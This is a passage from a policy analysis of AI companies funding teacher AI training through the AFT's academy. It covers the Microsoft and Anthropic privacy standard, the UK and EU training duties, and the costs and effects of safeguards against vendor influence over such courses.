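The union replied that it had joined the companies out of "strategic necessity, not blind trust". It argued that AI was coming into schools anyway, the federal government did not want the union's advice, and teachers who stayed away would have no influence over the tools. AFT also says it endorses no company and that members' worries about profit and privacy are valid. This is a reasonable argument for negotiating with AI companies but a less convincing one for taking their money, since a union can negotiate with a company that isn't paying it, though it might then have less bargaining power.

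In May 2026 the union's president, Randi Weingarten, said the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the training curriculum, according to *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026). They had been slower to accept the academy's standards on safety and privacy, because those would require changes to their products.

Weingarten's praise is the best evidence available on whether the companies interfered, but she has the most reason to say they didn't. She also criticised the companies in the same briefing, which makes her praise more believable. No outside body seems to have checked this. The companies could also have kept every promise and still gained, if teachers at the academy practise mainly on the funders' tools.

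The union's other positions are stronger evidence of independence, since its funders would not have asked for them. On the same day it called for bans on AI tools for elementary school pupils, screens before third grade and companion chatbots for children under 16, and for a tax on large technology companies. However, the bans would restrict pupils, while the academy trains teachers, and Weingarten did not propose limiting teachers' own use. The plan also called on the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI developers, which would in effect be a better arrangement than the union's own.

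### What the companies have signed

In September 2026 Microsoft became the first company to sign the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), a binding agreement on AI products. Under the standard, Microsoft can't use pupils' or teachers' data to train AI models, apart from a narrow exception for safety. School districts can ask Microsoft to add the same terms to their own contracts, and can then enforce them.

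To limit lock-in, the agreement requires that a school be able to export its data at any time, free and in standard formats, and it bars Microsoft from putting up technical or contractual barriers to moving to another supplier. Moving saved work can be harder for a school than learning a new product, so free export could make leaving a good deal easier. Some difficulty would remain, because a rival's product may not be able to run a custom chatbot that a teacher exports as a data file.

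The agreement also requires Microsoft to pay for an independent study of how well its school products work for different groups of pupils, including those with disabilities. The academy or a university chooses the researchers, who control the questions, methods and publication. Microsoft's staff may advise but can't delay or edit the results. A trial of AI courses could use almost the same wording.

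The agreement has some large gaps. It covers only products designed and marketed mainly for education, so it may not cover a general assistant that a school uses. It lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice, although some duties, such as the ban on training AI with school data, continue. None of its ten principles sets rules on who writes the academy's courses, but one clause does affect the teaching by committing the academy to tell teachers not to use AI for some purposes, such as grading without human review or predicting pupils' behaviour.

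Anthropic signed in November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026), based on the union's announcement, reports that the terms apply automatically to existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, Anthropic's free tool for schoolteachers. The union was also negotiating with OpenAI when Microsoft signed, according to *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026).

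The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), a highly partisan article, objects that the union signed the standard with a company that funds its academy. This is a conflict of interest, but the terms probably restrict Microsoft more than a typical school contract would, so the money doesn't seem to have bought a weak agreement. The children's advocacy group Fairplay made a more persuasive point in its *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026). It welcomed the privacy terms but feared that schools would mistake them for proof that AI products are safe and effective for pupils.

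The union's name on a standard could have the same effect on teachers. A teacher who sees that Microsoft and Anthropic have met it may reasonably choose them over a rival that hasn't signed. If that rival has equally good privacy terms, the standard has helped two of the academy's funders sell their products.

### Government schemes and duties

In the British scheme that Interface described, companies run the teaching, but Skills England, a government agency, wrote the benchmark for what a basic course must contain. The government wants 10 million workers to gain AI skills by 2030.

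Unlike a typical badge, a public benchmark limits what a company can leave out of its course. But a course can cover every required topic using only its maker's product. The scheme's badge also puts the government's name on a company's course, which learners may take as a recommendation of the product. A government that has promised to train 10 million people has its own reason to approve short courses that nearly everyone finishes.

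The European Union lets employers choose their staff's AI training. Article 4 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, makes organisations that provide or use AI systems responsible for their staff's AI literacy. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments to encourage such training, but organisations still appear to have the duty in some form. The Commission has said that organisations don't need a certificate to show compliance.

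The duty in Article 4 depends on what staff already know and where they will use AI, so a general 45-minute course would be a poor way for a hospital, for example, to meet it. But Article 4 doesn't bar sellers from providing the training, and a free course from the company that supplies the software is the easiest choice for a busy employer. A duty to train people can therefore increase sellers' influence unless it comes with some check on who provides the training.

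### What each safeguard would block

No single safeguard blocks all four routes by which company training can influence professionals.

| Safeguard | More use of AI | Product-specific skills | What the course leaves out | Goodwill and confidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No effect | No effect | Slight | Uncertain, and may backfire | Almost none |
| Outside examination | No effect | Reduces, if the exam uses several products | Reduces, if the exam covers the missing topics | Corrects overconfidence | A fee for every candidate |
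| Pooled funding | No effect | Reduces | Reduces bias between products | Reduces goodwill to one company | Companies may give less |
| Several products | Little effect | Reduces most | Reduces bias between products | Spreads goodwill around | Teachers' time, and more privacy checks |
| Publicly made courses | Can teach when not to use AI | No effect, if everyone practises on one tool | Reduces most | Removes goodwill from the course | Public money, and slower updates |

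These judgments are mostly inferences from how each safeguard works, because nobody seems to have tested them on AI courses.

Disclosure is the easiest rule to follow, since it can take one sentence, but it is probably the weakest. Experiments on disclosure in financial advice and medicine gave mixed results, and a badge with OpenAI's name on it already shows its source. Disclosure would be more useful later, when people with these credentials advise or train others. A principal who asks a teacher which chatbot to buy should know if the teacher's only training came from one of the bidders, and a local trainer who uses Google's slides could say so.

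An outside examination would make the credential more informative, but each candidate would add to the cost. If a supervised practical test cost $50 per person, testing the academy's 400,000 educators would cost $20 million, nearly its whole budget. It would make more sense to examine the few people in each district who advise on buying AI, and to let everyone else take a course without a formal credential.

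Pooled funding means several companies pay into one fund, and an independent body decides which courses to support. The academy already comes close to this, although Microsoft and OpenAI provide about 98 per cent of the money. Pooling weakens each company's influence over the course, but every contributor still wants schools to use more AI, so a pool of AI companies has little reason to pay for a lesson on doing without it.

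Companies also gain less from a pool than from courses on their own products, so they might give much less to it unless they wanted a good reputation or a government made them pay. The union's proposed technology tax could in principle solve this, but its stated purpose is to deal with job losses.

Teaching with several products would do the most to keep teachers' skills from being tied to one. At $40 an hour, a ten-minute comparison of two chatbots takes about $7 of a teacher's time. The larger burden falls on the district, which has to check a second tool's privacy terms before teachers can use it with real schoolwork. Practising with invented pupils would avoid most of that checking. The academy is unusually well placed to run such comparisons because it has three rival funders, and an objection from one of them would give the union useful information about that funder.

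Publicly made courses address the omissions most directly, because their designers don't lose sales by saying that a task is better done without AI. The cost per person depends mainly on how many people take the course. Suppose a course costs $2 million to make and $1 million a year to keep up to date. Over five years it would cost $17.50 each for 400,000 teachers, but $700 each for 10,000. Low enrollment therefore makes a public course expensive per person, and companies are better than most governments at getting people to sign up.

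A publicly owned course isn't necessarily neutral either, because a government that wants its economy to adopt AI quickly may have little interest in teaching people when to refuse it.

Copying ACCME's rule in full would go further than any of these, since it would stop AI companies from issuing credentials and keep their staff out of the teaching. It would also end the free courses that some poor districts rely on, or at least the badges that encourage people to finish them. ACCME's exception for device technicians suggests a milder version. Companies could still teach their products to anyone and award certificates for that training only. But a credential in AI literacy, or one that counts towards a professional's licence, would have to come from someone who doesn't sell AI.
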